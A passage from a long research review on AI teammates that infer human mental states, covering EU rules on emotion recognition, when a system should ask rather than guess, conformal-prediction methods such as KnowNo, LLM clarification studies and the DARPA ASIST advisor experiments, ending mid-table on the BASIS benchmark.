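A person's words can also provide context, but only if they vary with the emotion. Zhang, Chou and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio, before any training on their corpora, to transcribe each clip and then judge the emotion. This lowered its score on 22 of the 28 acted corpora, where actors often read the same sentences in every emotion, but raised it on six of the seven corpora of natural speech. A second model, Audio Flamingo 3, did worse with transcripts on all seven natural speech corpora.

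Having the models also describe the sound of the voice did not help. In 66 of the 70 combinations of model and corpus, the model did best when asked for only a transcript, only a description, or neither. The researchers suggest that models of this size may be unable to combine several sources of information well. Developers should therefore test whether an extra signal improves the system's judgements before adding it.

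### The European Union's rule

European law restricts emotion inference where AI teammates are most likely to work. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In Recital 44, lawmakers justify the ban by citing such systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues used the same three criteria. Lawmakers also cite the imbalance of power between employers and workers, so more accurate systems would not remove every reason for the ban.

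The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

| What a system does at work | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Infers emotions from faces, voices, typing patterns, heartbeats or EEG | Within the ban, because these are biometric data |
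| Infers emotions from the content of written text | Outside the ban |
| Notes that someone is smiling, without inferring an emotion | Outside the ban |
| Detects fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Monitors employees' general stress levels | Prohibited |
| Measures stress where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone handles dangerous chemicals | Allowed, but not for assessing performance |

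An AI teammate that monitored a medic's stress in a burning building might qualify for the safety exception, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. The system must protect life or health, its use must be strictly necessary, and the employer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. If a short question over the radio would be enough, continuous monitoring would be hard to justify. Systems that qualify still count as high-risk under the Act and must meet further requirements. How the rules apply to mental workload is less clear, because it resembles both fatigue and stress in some ways.

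It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. The article mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that lawmakers seem to have left intentions out. But the Commission says the ban does cover intentions inferred from biometric data, which it says can include gait and eye movements. If the Commission is right, an AI teammate that used the medic's gait or gaze to judge what she meant to do next might also need the safety exception.

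The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August that year. About a year after the ban took effect, authorities had not announced any action under the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

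## When should an AI teammate ask instead of guess?

After the medic says "Leave this one", an AI teammate that has "room unsafe" on its list of possible explanations gives it a probability of 0.42. Suppose a colleague is free to go in for the casualty, and sending him is worth +10 if the room is safe, and −40 if it is unsafe. Doing nothing is worth 0. The AI teammate could also ask the medic whether the room is safe, and send the colleague in only if she says it is. Asking takes time and attention, which subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome. Assume for now that her answer is always true.

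Sending him: 0.58 × 10 + 0.42 × (−40) = −11

Asking first: 0.58 × 10 + 0.42 × 0 − 2 = 3.8

Asking is the best choice because the answer can change what the system does. Without the answer, the best choice is to do nothing, so the answer is worth 5.8 before subtracting the disruption caused by asking. If the medic were doing chest compressions, that disruption might exceed 5.8, and the system should then hold the colleague back without asking.

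| Chance that the room is unsafe | Send him | Ask first | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.0 | 7.8 | 0 | Send him |
| 20% | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | Ask |
| 42% | −11.0 | 3.8 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | −35.0 | −1.0 | 0 | Do nothing |

With these values, asking is best when the chance of danger is between 5% and 80%. The lower limit is the penalty for asking divided by the harm the question could prevent (2 / 40), so when the possible harm is greater, asking is justified at a lower chance of danger.

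A system with the original three explanations gives "unsafe" no probability at all. It calculates that sending the colleague is worth 10 and asking is worth 8, so it sends him. Lowering the penalty for asking wouldn't help, because even with no penalty, asking would only tie with sending him. Adding "some other reason" to the list may not be enough. In the earlier example, that entry had a probability of about 4% after the medic's remark, which is just below the 5% limit even if every unlisted reason is as dangerous as a weak floor. It rose to 69%, where asking is best, only when she taped the door shut.

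### When her actions answer the question

A system can sometimes learn what someone wants by watching instead of asking. Suppose the medic radios "Bring me the red bag", and there are two red bags, a burns kit and an airway kit. Bringing the right bag scores +10, bringing the wrong one scores −10, and asking a question again subtracts 2. If the bags are equally likely, guessing averages 0 and asking averages 8. Then she starts up the stairs towards a burns patient, which she is 19 times as likely to do if she wants the burns kit as if she wants the airway kit. This raises the probability that she wants the burns kit to 95%. Guessing now averages 9, so it is better than asking.

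Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that makes this kind of inference. It models a person as someone who plans for both partners at once, carries out her own part, and sometimes puts a piece of the plan into words. For each possible goal, it works out such a plan and calculates how well the plan explains what she did and said:

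P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

The choice rule with β gives the likelihood of the actions. A language model estimates the likelihood of the words, for example how probable "Can you pass me the red key?" is if the plan is for the assistant to hand over key 2.

CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the calculation. Otherwise, it might take its own inaction as evidence that she wants something she can get without help.

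The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the game of doors, keys and gems, and 25 in a simulated household. In one game problem, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and CLIPS infers from her movements which gem she is heading for and which key she needs. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In the household, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and CLIPS brings three of each.

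| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal, game | Probability given to the true goal, household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The game has four gems, so guessing would score 0.25, and using actions alone scored hardly higher. People who saw the same problems averaged 0.67. The gain from combining actions and words depends on the choice of problems, which the researchers wrote to vary how much each reveals.

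CLIPS can also help without resolving the ambiguity. When the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it picks the one that leads to both of the gems she may want. In general, it chooses the action with the least expected effort across the goals that remain plausible. Asking is worthwhile only if those goals call for different actions. For example, "Leave this one" could mean that a colleague should go into the room or that he should stay out.

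These tests used a simulated person and a short list of possible goals. CLIPS also can't ask questions. Its rule for choosing actions assumes, in effect, that all doubt will disappear after the next step, so the rule would never lead it to take an extra step just to get information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work.

### A threshold for asking

The calculations about the room and the bags require a value for every outcome and reliable probabilities, and developers often have neither. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. KnowNo requires only a target success rate and a set of worked examples. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one at least as often as the developer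 requires.

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold, which the developers set beforehand using examples with known answers.
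4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose developers are setting the threshold from nine calibration cases, in which the model assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 to the right answer. They want the set of answers that pass the threshold to include the right one at least 80% of the time. They multiply 0.8 by one more than the number of cases, which gives 8, and use the eighth-highest probability, 0.30, as the threshold. After "Leave this one", both "more urgent case" (0.50) and "room unsafe" (0.42) pass, so the system asks. With the closed list, only "more urgent case" (0.86) passes, so the system acts.

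The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. If a new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the probability that the model gives to its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places it reaches the threshold. This gives the guarantee, in which ε is the error rate the developers accept:

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

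The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With a poor model, the method sets a lower threshold, so more options remain and the system asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B, the method still reached its target of 85%, but the system asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

They used 400 calibration cases and made the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular cases collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to a right answer at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

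The researchers tried this on real robots. One robot sorted toy food by a person's tastes but had been told only some of them. Another worked in an office kitchen and got requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there were two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | In 92% of trials |
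| Food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | Never |

The method hit its targets for how often it chose the right plan. The robots completed tasks less often than that because they sometimes failed to carry out a good plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The method asked for help often, but less often than a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a set level. When tuned to choose the right plan equally often, the simpler rule asked in every food trial and in 81% of kitchen trials.

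### What the guarantee leaves out

The ranking argument fails if the new case comes from a different source than the calibration cases, as it does in a novel situation. Even when the source is the same, the guarantee holds only on average across cases. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases are familiar and 10% are strange. A system could include the right option in 92% of familiar cases and only 22% of strange ones, and still meet a target of 85%. If half the cases on a new crew's first day were strange, its overall rate would fall to 57%. Developers could recalibrate with cases from the new crew. Labelling 400 examples took the KnowNo team one and a half to four hours, so a crew could do this between exercises but not during a fire.

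The method also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If "room unsafe" had a probability of 0.20 and "more urgent case" had 0.72, only the second would pass a threshold of 0.30, so the system would act without asking. By the earlier calculation, sending the colleague would average 0 and asking would average 6. The developers could lower ε until the dangerous option passed the threshold, but the system would then also ask more questions about which bag to bring.

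Option E partly makes up for the closed list, because a person who receives it can supply the missing answer. But this works only if the language model assigns option E enough probability to pass the threshold, and a model that already has a plausible explanation may not do so.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this weakness in a successor to KnowNo. The robot's control program proposes ten ways of moving. A second model predicts how each would turn out, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text, describes the outcomes in words. Another vision-language model compares these descriptions, plus the option "none of the above", with the instruction. Conformal prediction again produces the set, but the robot can now respond in three ways.

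| What remains in the set | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| More than one option | Asks a question in words |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks a person to take the controls, and learns from the correction |

In one of their examples, the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", and all ten proposed movements go to the right-hand hole. A model that rates the options directly will confidently choose the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the user might mean and estimate how likely each meaning is. The program then combines these estimates:

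P(option) = sum over meanings of P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

If the model assigns a 10% chance to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" receives about 10%, because no proposed movement reaches the left-hand hole. The system therefore accounts for a possibility missing from its list of movements. But this works only if the model includes left-handed users among the possibilities, just as the AI teammate needs someone or something to identify unsafe floors as a possibility.

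Researchers tested a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins. Twenty of the instructions were ambiguous. The control program alone succeeded on 35% of these, and adding an uncalibrated model to pick among its movements raised this to 50%. With calibrated questions, the robot succeeded on 65%, and after learning from human corrections, on 80%. Each gain was only three trials. People had to guide the robot for about 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. The researchers counted a spoken question as one step.

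The test instructions came from the same set as the calibration instructions, so these results provide little evidence about new kinds of request. The guarantee also depends on the predicted outcomes and their descriptions being right. Since learning changes how the robot moves, someone has to recalibrate it afterwards.

### Doubt about the request, doubt about the action

An AI teammate can be unsure because the request is vague or because the task is hard, and asking the user usually helps only when the request is vague. The medic can explain what "Leave this one" meant, but she may not know whether the colleague can carry the casualty alone.

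In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has a language-model agent report the two kinds of doubt as separate numbers at every step. The agent rates its confidence that its next action will advance the task and estimates, from 0 to 1, how much the request leaves out. If that estimate reaches a threshold, the agent asks for clarification, however confident it is in its next action. The method requires only an added instruction, with no further training or access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

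He tested the method with five language models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after making half of the requests too vague to carry out. He measured performance with the F1 score, which here penalises both missed vague requests and needless questions. On the household tasks, the method's average score was 73% higher than that of an earlier method that reports a single confidence, and 36% higher than that of one that also remembers its past confidence. The method was the best for all five models on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks.

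The score doesn't show whether the agents asked good questions. The share of vague requests is also much higher than most crews would tolerate, which makes questions look more useful than they would be at work. For example, an agent might ask for clarification on 80% of vague requests and 20% of clear ones. Its questions would be justified 80% of the time if half of all requests were vague, but only 17% of the time if 5% were. In the second case, about five out of six questions would interrupt someone unnecessarily.

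### Do language models ask when they are unsure?

In these systems, a program or a special instruction makes the model ask. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how often models ask without either. In their puzzle task, a person called the Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells an AI Worker which pieces to place. Only the Worker sees the 24 available pieces, many of which look alike, and the Helper can't see which ones the Worker places. "The pink spiral piece" may sound precise to the Helper but fit two pieces.

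The Worker, GPT-4.1, placed the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. The researchers compared three measures of its confidence. The token probability was the probability the model gave to the piece's number as it wrote its move. The second measure rescaled the token probability with a single number, one of the corrections that Guo and colleagues tested. For the elicited belief, the researchers separately asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the one the Helper meant.

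| Measure | Average confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Rescaled token probability | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Elicited belief | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The elicited beliefs were much better calibrated than the raw token probabilities, though rescaling those probabilities worked nearly as well. Asking the model also works without token probabilities, which were unavailable for the two newer models in the study, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. None of the three measures separated right placements from wrong ones well. An AUROC of 0.65 means that a right placement received higher confidence than a wrong one only about two times in three.

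Poelitz and colleagues then replayed recorded turns to all three models while changing either the instruction or the available pieces. When they made the instructions vaguer, from a full description with the piece's number down to "Place the next piece", the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. The models' stated uncertainty also rose, from the equivalent of an even split among about 4 pieces to an even split among about 16.

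Adding look-alike pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' stated uncertainty. A well-calibrated observer who sees six similar spirals should divide its belief among them. The models mostly kept a single top guess and sometimes moved it to the wrong spiral. With images, the top guess changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes went to a look-alike, compared with about 15% by chance. A rule to ask when uncertainty is high will therefore miss many of these errors. The AI teammate could fail in the same way in a corridor of identical doors, where "the second room" depends on which end the medic counts from.

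Models seldom asked even when they were unsure. In the image version, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instruction turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were at least partly well placed, since it asked on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of those where the Worker had chosen the right one. Given written descriptions of the pieces instead of images, GPT-5 asked more often (23.8%), but the difference between those two kinds of turns was no longer significant. Because these were replays, they can't show what the Helper would have answered or whether the answer would have helped.

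### What a partner does with a warning

An AI teammate can also say what it has done and how sure it is, and leave it to a person to object. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 adults in the United Kingdom, who took the Helper's place and judged recorded turns. The Worker had chosen the right piece in only about 36% of those turns. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants received | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
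|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with expressions of doubt on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with expressions of doubt chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. The Worker often just repeated the Helper's own words, which gave people nothing to check. Wrong acceptances fell from 78% to 36%. Precise descriptions accounted for the first 21 points of that drop. The other 21 came from expressions of doubt that the researchers added to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. No working system could do this, because it would have to know which placements were wrong.

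A system that relies on its own uncertainty does worse. On the study's turns, the rule based on GPT-4.1's elicited beliefs flagged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of the flagged placements were wrong, compared with about 64% if turns were flagged at random. Participants accepted the right placements it flagged 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw the description alone. They accepted the wrong placements it failed to flag slightly more often than they did without any hedges (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

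The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence is only suggestive, since none of the differences between these hedges and plain descriptions was statistically significant. Whether the hedges do harm also depends on the stakes. In 100 turns like those in the study, the model's own hedges would lead people to reject about 7 more right placements and 4 more wrong ones. In a puzzle, that does more harm than good, but it would be worthwhile if each wrong acceptance lost 40 and each right one gained 10, as with the unsafe room.

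The safer lesson is to use precise descriptions. They didn't change how often people accepted correct placements, and they work without the system having to detect its own errors. The AI teammate could announce, "Sending Tom into the third room on the left, the one you passed", and give the medic a chance to stop him.

### Too many questions and wrong answers

How much a question burdens a partner depends on when it comes and how many came before it. A system that asks at almost every step saves its partner little work, and KnowNo's robot asked in nine out of ten food-sorting trials. More reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce the number of questions. When Yuan and colleagues had their model reason step by step before rating the options, it overestimated ambiguity so often that some versions asked nearly every time.

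If a mistake is easy to reverse, the system can act on its best guess and let people correct it. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) presents a robot arm that interprets a brief push as one of five instructions: move this way, keep clear, slow down, stop or switch to the other target. It distinguished them with an F1 score of 0.904. Pushing the arm takes less effort than answering a question, and people only need to do it when something is going wrong. This works when a robot reaches for the wrong part, but a correction comes too late if a floor is already giving way.

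The medic may also answer wrongly because she mishears the question, thinks of a different room, or misjudges the floor. If she is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the true answer is, asking about the room is worth 1.5 instead of 3.8. At 20% it is worth −0.7, and the system would do better to hold the colleague back without asking her. Asking breaks even at an error rate of about 17%.

KnowNo's guarantee of task success assumes that people always choose the right option when the robot offers it. If a system always asks, the options it offers include the right one 85% of the time, and people then choose correctly 90% of the time, its success rate falls from 85% to about 77%. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work.

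An AI teammate can treat an answer like any other cue and estimate how much more likely that answer is if the room is safe than if it isn't. People who saw only the Worker's original messages accepted 79% of right placements and 78% of wrong ones. A "yes" from someone in that position has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a 58% chance that the room is safe stays at 58%. If the descriptions were precise and the hedges perfectly placed, the ratio would be about 2 and a "yes" would raise the chance to 74%, still below the 80% at which sending the colleague breaks even.

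Unlike those participants, who had little information, the medic has looked into the room. Her knowledge is useful only if the question lets her share it. "Sending Tom in now, okay?" invites a quick yes from a medic who is busy and may not realise which room he is entering. "Why should we leave the third room on the left?" takes longer to answer, but it lets her say that the floor is giving way, even if floors weren't on the list.

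## Does inferring mental states make an AI a better teammate?

An AI teammate can infer mental states well and still add little to a team. Suppose it correctly infers that the medic thinks the room is empty. This helps only if the system sends a useful message in time and the medic takes it in and acts on it. If the inference is right 80% of the time, the message is useful in 70% of those cases, and she can act on 60% of those useful messages, the AI teammate helps about 34% of the time. Perfect inference would raise this only to 42%.

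DARPA's four-year ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) used the video game Minecraft to study how AI can infer teammates' mental states and help the team. ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reports that researchers at Arizona State University collected data from 1,160 games, which it calls the largest public dataset on teams of people and AI. Six research groups built AI systems, six contributed social science, and another designed the experiments and scored the results.

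### What the AI systems could tell about a rescue team

The programme began with people playing alone. Huang et al. (2023) had 57 players search a building for 24 lightly injured victims, worth 10 points each, and 10 badly injured victims, who were worth 30 points each but died after five minutes. A third of the players learned what the victims were worth and how to interpret a device that beeped twice at a door if a badly injured victim was inside. Another third learned only what the victims were worth, and the rest learned neither. AI systems and three human observers then inferred from each player's actions which training the player had received, and predicted which kind of victim the player would rescue next. Only three of the six AI systems attempted both tasks.

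In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021), 64 teams of three each carried out two 15-minute rescue missions. Each player had an incomplete map that showed a section of the building missing from the other two maps. Players could also leave numbered blocks as signals. In two players' keys, a 1 meant "no victim here" and a 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's key reversed these meanings, and nobody told the team.

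The reversed key is a version of the Sally-Anne test. If a teammate marks an empty room with a 1 block, the player with the reversed key should believe there is a victim inside and go in. To predict this, an observer has to consider what the block means to that player rather than to the teammate who placed it.

Freeman and colleagues scored six AI systems on four measures, using 24 missions that the developers had not received for training.

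| What the system had to infer or predict | Correct answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The team's final score | The score it reached | 0 |
| Which map each player had | The maps the researchers handed out | 17% |
| Which key each player had | The keys the researchers handed out | 33% |
| Whether the player with the odd key would enter a room marked by a teammate | What the player did | 50% |

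Two or three human observers, depending on the measure, did the same tasks from video and sound. The six AI systems nearly always did better than guessing, but the human observers did better than all six on every measure. The gap was wider for the two measures that involved false beliefs than for the maps and the team's score. The systems used different methods, including inverse planning, neural networks and Bayesian models of what each player believed, and none was consistently the best.

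Averaged over the four measures, people exceeded guessing by 0.47 and the AI systems by 0.35. These averages overstate how well both inferred mental states, because one of the measures is accuracy in predicting the team's score, calculated as 1 minus the typical error divided by the average score. If teams averaged 500 points with a standard deviation of 100, an observer who predicted 500 every time would score 0.8 without watching any missions, but the table gives guessing a 0.

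The AI systems got better at identifying the keys as a mission went on, as expected with more evidence, but they did not reliably get better at identifying the maps. Other researchers in the programme found that players often did not use their maps, so the players' behaviour may have provided little evidence about them.

This also weakens the answer key. Kolb and Feigh had to pause their cooking game to ask players what they believed, whereas Freeman and colleagues already knew what information each player had received. But a player who never looks at her map doesn't know what is on it, so a system that correctly inferred her ignorance would be marked wrong.

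### Six AI advisors, a human advisor and no advisor

The AI systems only observed in the second study, but in the third they gave advice. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) describes the new task, which had fixed roles. The medic could identify victims' injuries, the engineer could clear rubble, and the transporter moved fastest and carried a device that detected victims in a room. The team had to find the victims, treat them and carry them to the collection point for their injury.

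The AI advisors received a record of everything the players did and what was in their field of view. They also had questionnaire results on each player's gaming experience, sense of direction and ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. They did not know in advance where the victims were. They could send text messages to one player, two players or the whole team.

*TRIBE* (2026), a paper on predicting team performance from communication, describes eight conditions: one for each of six AI advisors, one with a human advisor and one with no advisor. Each team did two 17-minute missions, and each mission began with two minutes of planning.

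In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) were surprised to find that teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams without one. In the second study, the human observers had read players better than the AI systems did, so the human advisor should have had an advantage if good advice depended mainly on reading people.

The advice may still have helped. Pynadath and colleagues tested their own AI advisor with 13 teams. If the conditions with a human advisor and no advisor had about as many teams, the comparison was likely to detect a benefit only if it was very large, about one standard deviation in the score.

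Teams with Pynadath and colleagues' advisor had the lowest scores and completed the smallest share of the tasks they started. The advisor estimated how well the team was coordinating, motivating and monitoring itself, but it had no model of the rescue task. It also sent the fewest messages, and its teams tended to start with less gaming skill. However, these teams scored highest for collective effort, ahead even of the teams with a human advisor.

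Pynadath and colleagues also compared players' behaviour before and after certain messages. One message reported that a player had not responded to a teammate's requests, and this problem became less frequent afterwards in 12 of 18 missions. If each mission had an even chance of improving, a result at least that good would occur about 12% of the time. The improvement may also have come without the message, because when an advisor steps in at an unusually bad moment, things often get better anyway. Another message suggested that someone help a player with many unanswered requests. That problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions, and its frequency had almost no connection with the final score.

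### Facts helped, encouragement did not

Because the advisors differed so much, Williams and colleagues sorted their messages by content and examined how each kind related to a team's score in its second mission. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) separately reports the results for messages about mental states. The correlations below use each kind's share of the messages a team received.

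| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Five treated victims need transport | 3% | 0.32 |
| Progress | Three minutes are left | 7% | 0.25 |
| Someone's mental state | Blue seems to need help with a victim | 14% | −0.08 |
| Encouragement | Great job, keep going | 30% | −0.24 |

Teams scored higher when a larger share of their messages were information and progress reports. Teams that received a larger share of encouragement scored lower and rescued fewer critically injured victims. Encouragement was therefore the least useful kind of message, but the advisors sent it most often. In one mission, a team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, as well as 11 copies of another compliment. Williams and colleagues suggest that such messages may have distracted people.

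Messages that stated what someone seemed to think or need bear most directly on whether inference helps, and the evidence on them is mixed. Their share had no significant relationship with the score, but a larger number of them went with lower scores (r = −0.29). One possible explanation is that players already knew what the messages told them. The example about Blue tells a player that he needs help, which he has probably noticed. Williams and colleagues consider a different message more promising. It tells a player that the medic appears to be treating victims regardless of how badly injured they are, and that he should coordinate with her. He may not already know this about his teammate.

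Low scores may instead reflect difficulties that prompted the messages. Players who struggle to rescue a victim prompt messages about needing help, so low-scoring teams would receive more of them even if the messages did no harm. None of these correlations can distinguish between the two explanations. They are also modest, since even the strongest accounts for only about 10% of the variation in scores. Because the table uses shares, a team with a larger share of encouragement necessarily had a smaller share of something else.

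An advisor that sent a lot of encouragement may also have been worse in other ways. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by analysing each advisor's teams separately, using 2,067 messages from 232 missions. Encouragement still correlated with lower scores for one advisor's teams (r = −0.56) and with fewer rescues of critically injured victims for another's (r = −0.61). Information correlated with higher scores for one advisor's teams (r = 0.54), as did progress reports for another's (r = 0.57).

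Messages about mental states looked better in this analysis. With one advisor, teams that received a larger share of these messages placed more of the markers that players used to share what they had found (r = 0.60). With another, teams that received a larger share removed more out-of-date markers (r = 0.71). But these correlations come from few teams, and Bendell and colleagues stress that their analysis was exploratory. At the 5% significance level they used, about five in every hundred pairs of unrelated measures would appear correlated by chance.

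In their results, teams that received a larger share of reminders about markers from one advisor placed fewer markers (r = −0.60). The reminders may have annoyed people, but it is more likely that teams prompted more reminders by neglecting their markers.

Asking teams what they think of an AI's advice does not replace measuring its effect. In ASIST's last study, teams defused bombs with the help of an AI advisor. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports that teams whose traits suggested more potential for the task and for teamwork rated the advisor higher, but that team performance had no significant effect on the ratings. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, an account of the same line of research, suggests that AI could be especially valuable to weaker teams. If so, the teams that would benefit most from an advisor may give it the lowest ratings.

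### Did the task need a mind-reader?

Gurney, who helped build the advisor whose teams scored lowest, later criticised the programme's design. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026), he argues that players could excel at the ASIST tasks without much social interaction. The AI advisors therefore had little need to infer mental states, although he says they still made valuable contributions. He blames the task and does not think the results show that such inference is unimportant.

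The reversed keys in the second study are a partial exception. They created a misunderstanding that an advisor could have corrected with one sentence, such as "Blue thinks your 1 means a victim." But the AI systems gave no advice in that study. They did give advice in the third study, but there each marker meant the same thing to every player. Players' roles still gave them different information, but they could share it by talking or placing markers.

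Gurney proposes a rule for when a system should reason about another mind at all. In simplified form, it should do so if

a × information gap + b × (1 − ease of solving the problem directly) + c × mismatch in ability > threshold

The information gap is how much the two parties' information differs. The mismatch is the system's estimate of how far its own reasoning ability is above or below the other party's. a, b and c are weights. If the AI teammate and the medic can both see a casualty in an open hall, the information gap is small and what to do is obvious, so the system can skip the inference. If the medic is relying on an outdated "all clear", the gap is large.

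Gurney has not yet set the weights or tested the rule, and he designed it for conflicts between two parties, where judging an opponent's ability matters more than it would in a rescue crew. He describes an information gap as necessary, since without one there is nothing to infer, yet the other two terms in his equation can exceed the threshold when the gap is zero. He acknowledges that multiplying by the gap would fit the idea better, but prefers to add the terms until experimental evidence can settle the choice.

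Gurney recommends a fair test using tasks where uneven information and complexity together make it necessary to reason about other minds. The attention that messages take also matters. Suppose the AI teammate knows 20 facts about the building and the medic lacks two of them. Each missing fact is worth 10 to her, and reading any message takes attention worth 1. If the AI infers which facts she lacks, it might identify 80% of them and wrongly pick out 10% of those she already has, so it would send 3.4 messages on average.

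| What the AI teammate sends | Value if a message costs 1 | Value if a message costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 facts | 0 | 18.0 |
| The facts it infers she lacks | 12.6 | 15.7 |
| Exactly the two facts she lacks | 18.0 | 19.8 |

When a teammate has little attention to spare, an AI that infers which facts she needs, even imperfectly, is far better than one that sends her everything. But sending everything is better if messages take almost no effort to send and read, because imperfect inference can leave out a fact she needs. An experiment with such easy messages could find no benefit from a system that would be very useful when attention is scarce.

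A fair test would also need to separate inference from the advisor's other abilities. None of the eight conditions in ASIST's third study used the same advisor with its inference switched off. A developer could compare three versions of the AI teammate that know the same facts about the building. One would ignore what the medic believes, another would infer it, and the third would receive her actual beliefs from the experimenters. If the third version did no better than the first, improving the inference would not help on that task. If it did much better, the second version's results would show how much of that benefit the AI achieves through inference.

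Williams and colleagues sorted messages by content, not accuracy, so their results cannot resolve this question either. They would have counted a wrong statement about the medic's intentions the same as a right one.

### When the request rests on a mistake

Researchers have made some of the missing comparisons with language models instead of rescue advisors. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give better help when they consider why a person asked for something. In one example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks an AI to reinstall the package. It is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages. Reinstalling the package would fulfil the request but leave the error in place.

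In the rescue example, the medic might say, "Bring the stretcher to room 12", because she believes the casualty is still there. An AI teammate could understand her words and still fail to help if it sends the stretcher to room 12 when he has crawled into room 14.

BASIS contains 390 cases of this kind: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about education, 100 about software and 70 about culture. For each one, a language model used material from an existing dataset to write what the user had observed, mistakenly believed and asked for. It then wrote ten turns of earlier conversation with evidence about the user's belief and background. Another automated step scored the cases for quality, and human raters gave them similar scores.

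Ruan and colleagues presented each case in two ways. In the separate condition, a model had to state the user's belief, describe the user's background and solve the problem in three independent calls, so its solution could not use the other two answers. In the guided condition, it had to infer the belief and background first, then use them to solve the problem, all in one call. The table shows solution scores out of 100, averaged across the four subjects using the paper's results.

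| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with 5 turns of history | Guided, with 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 60.4 | 68.4 |
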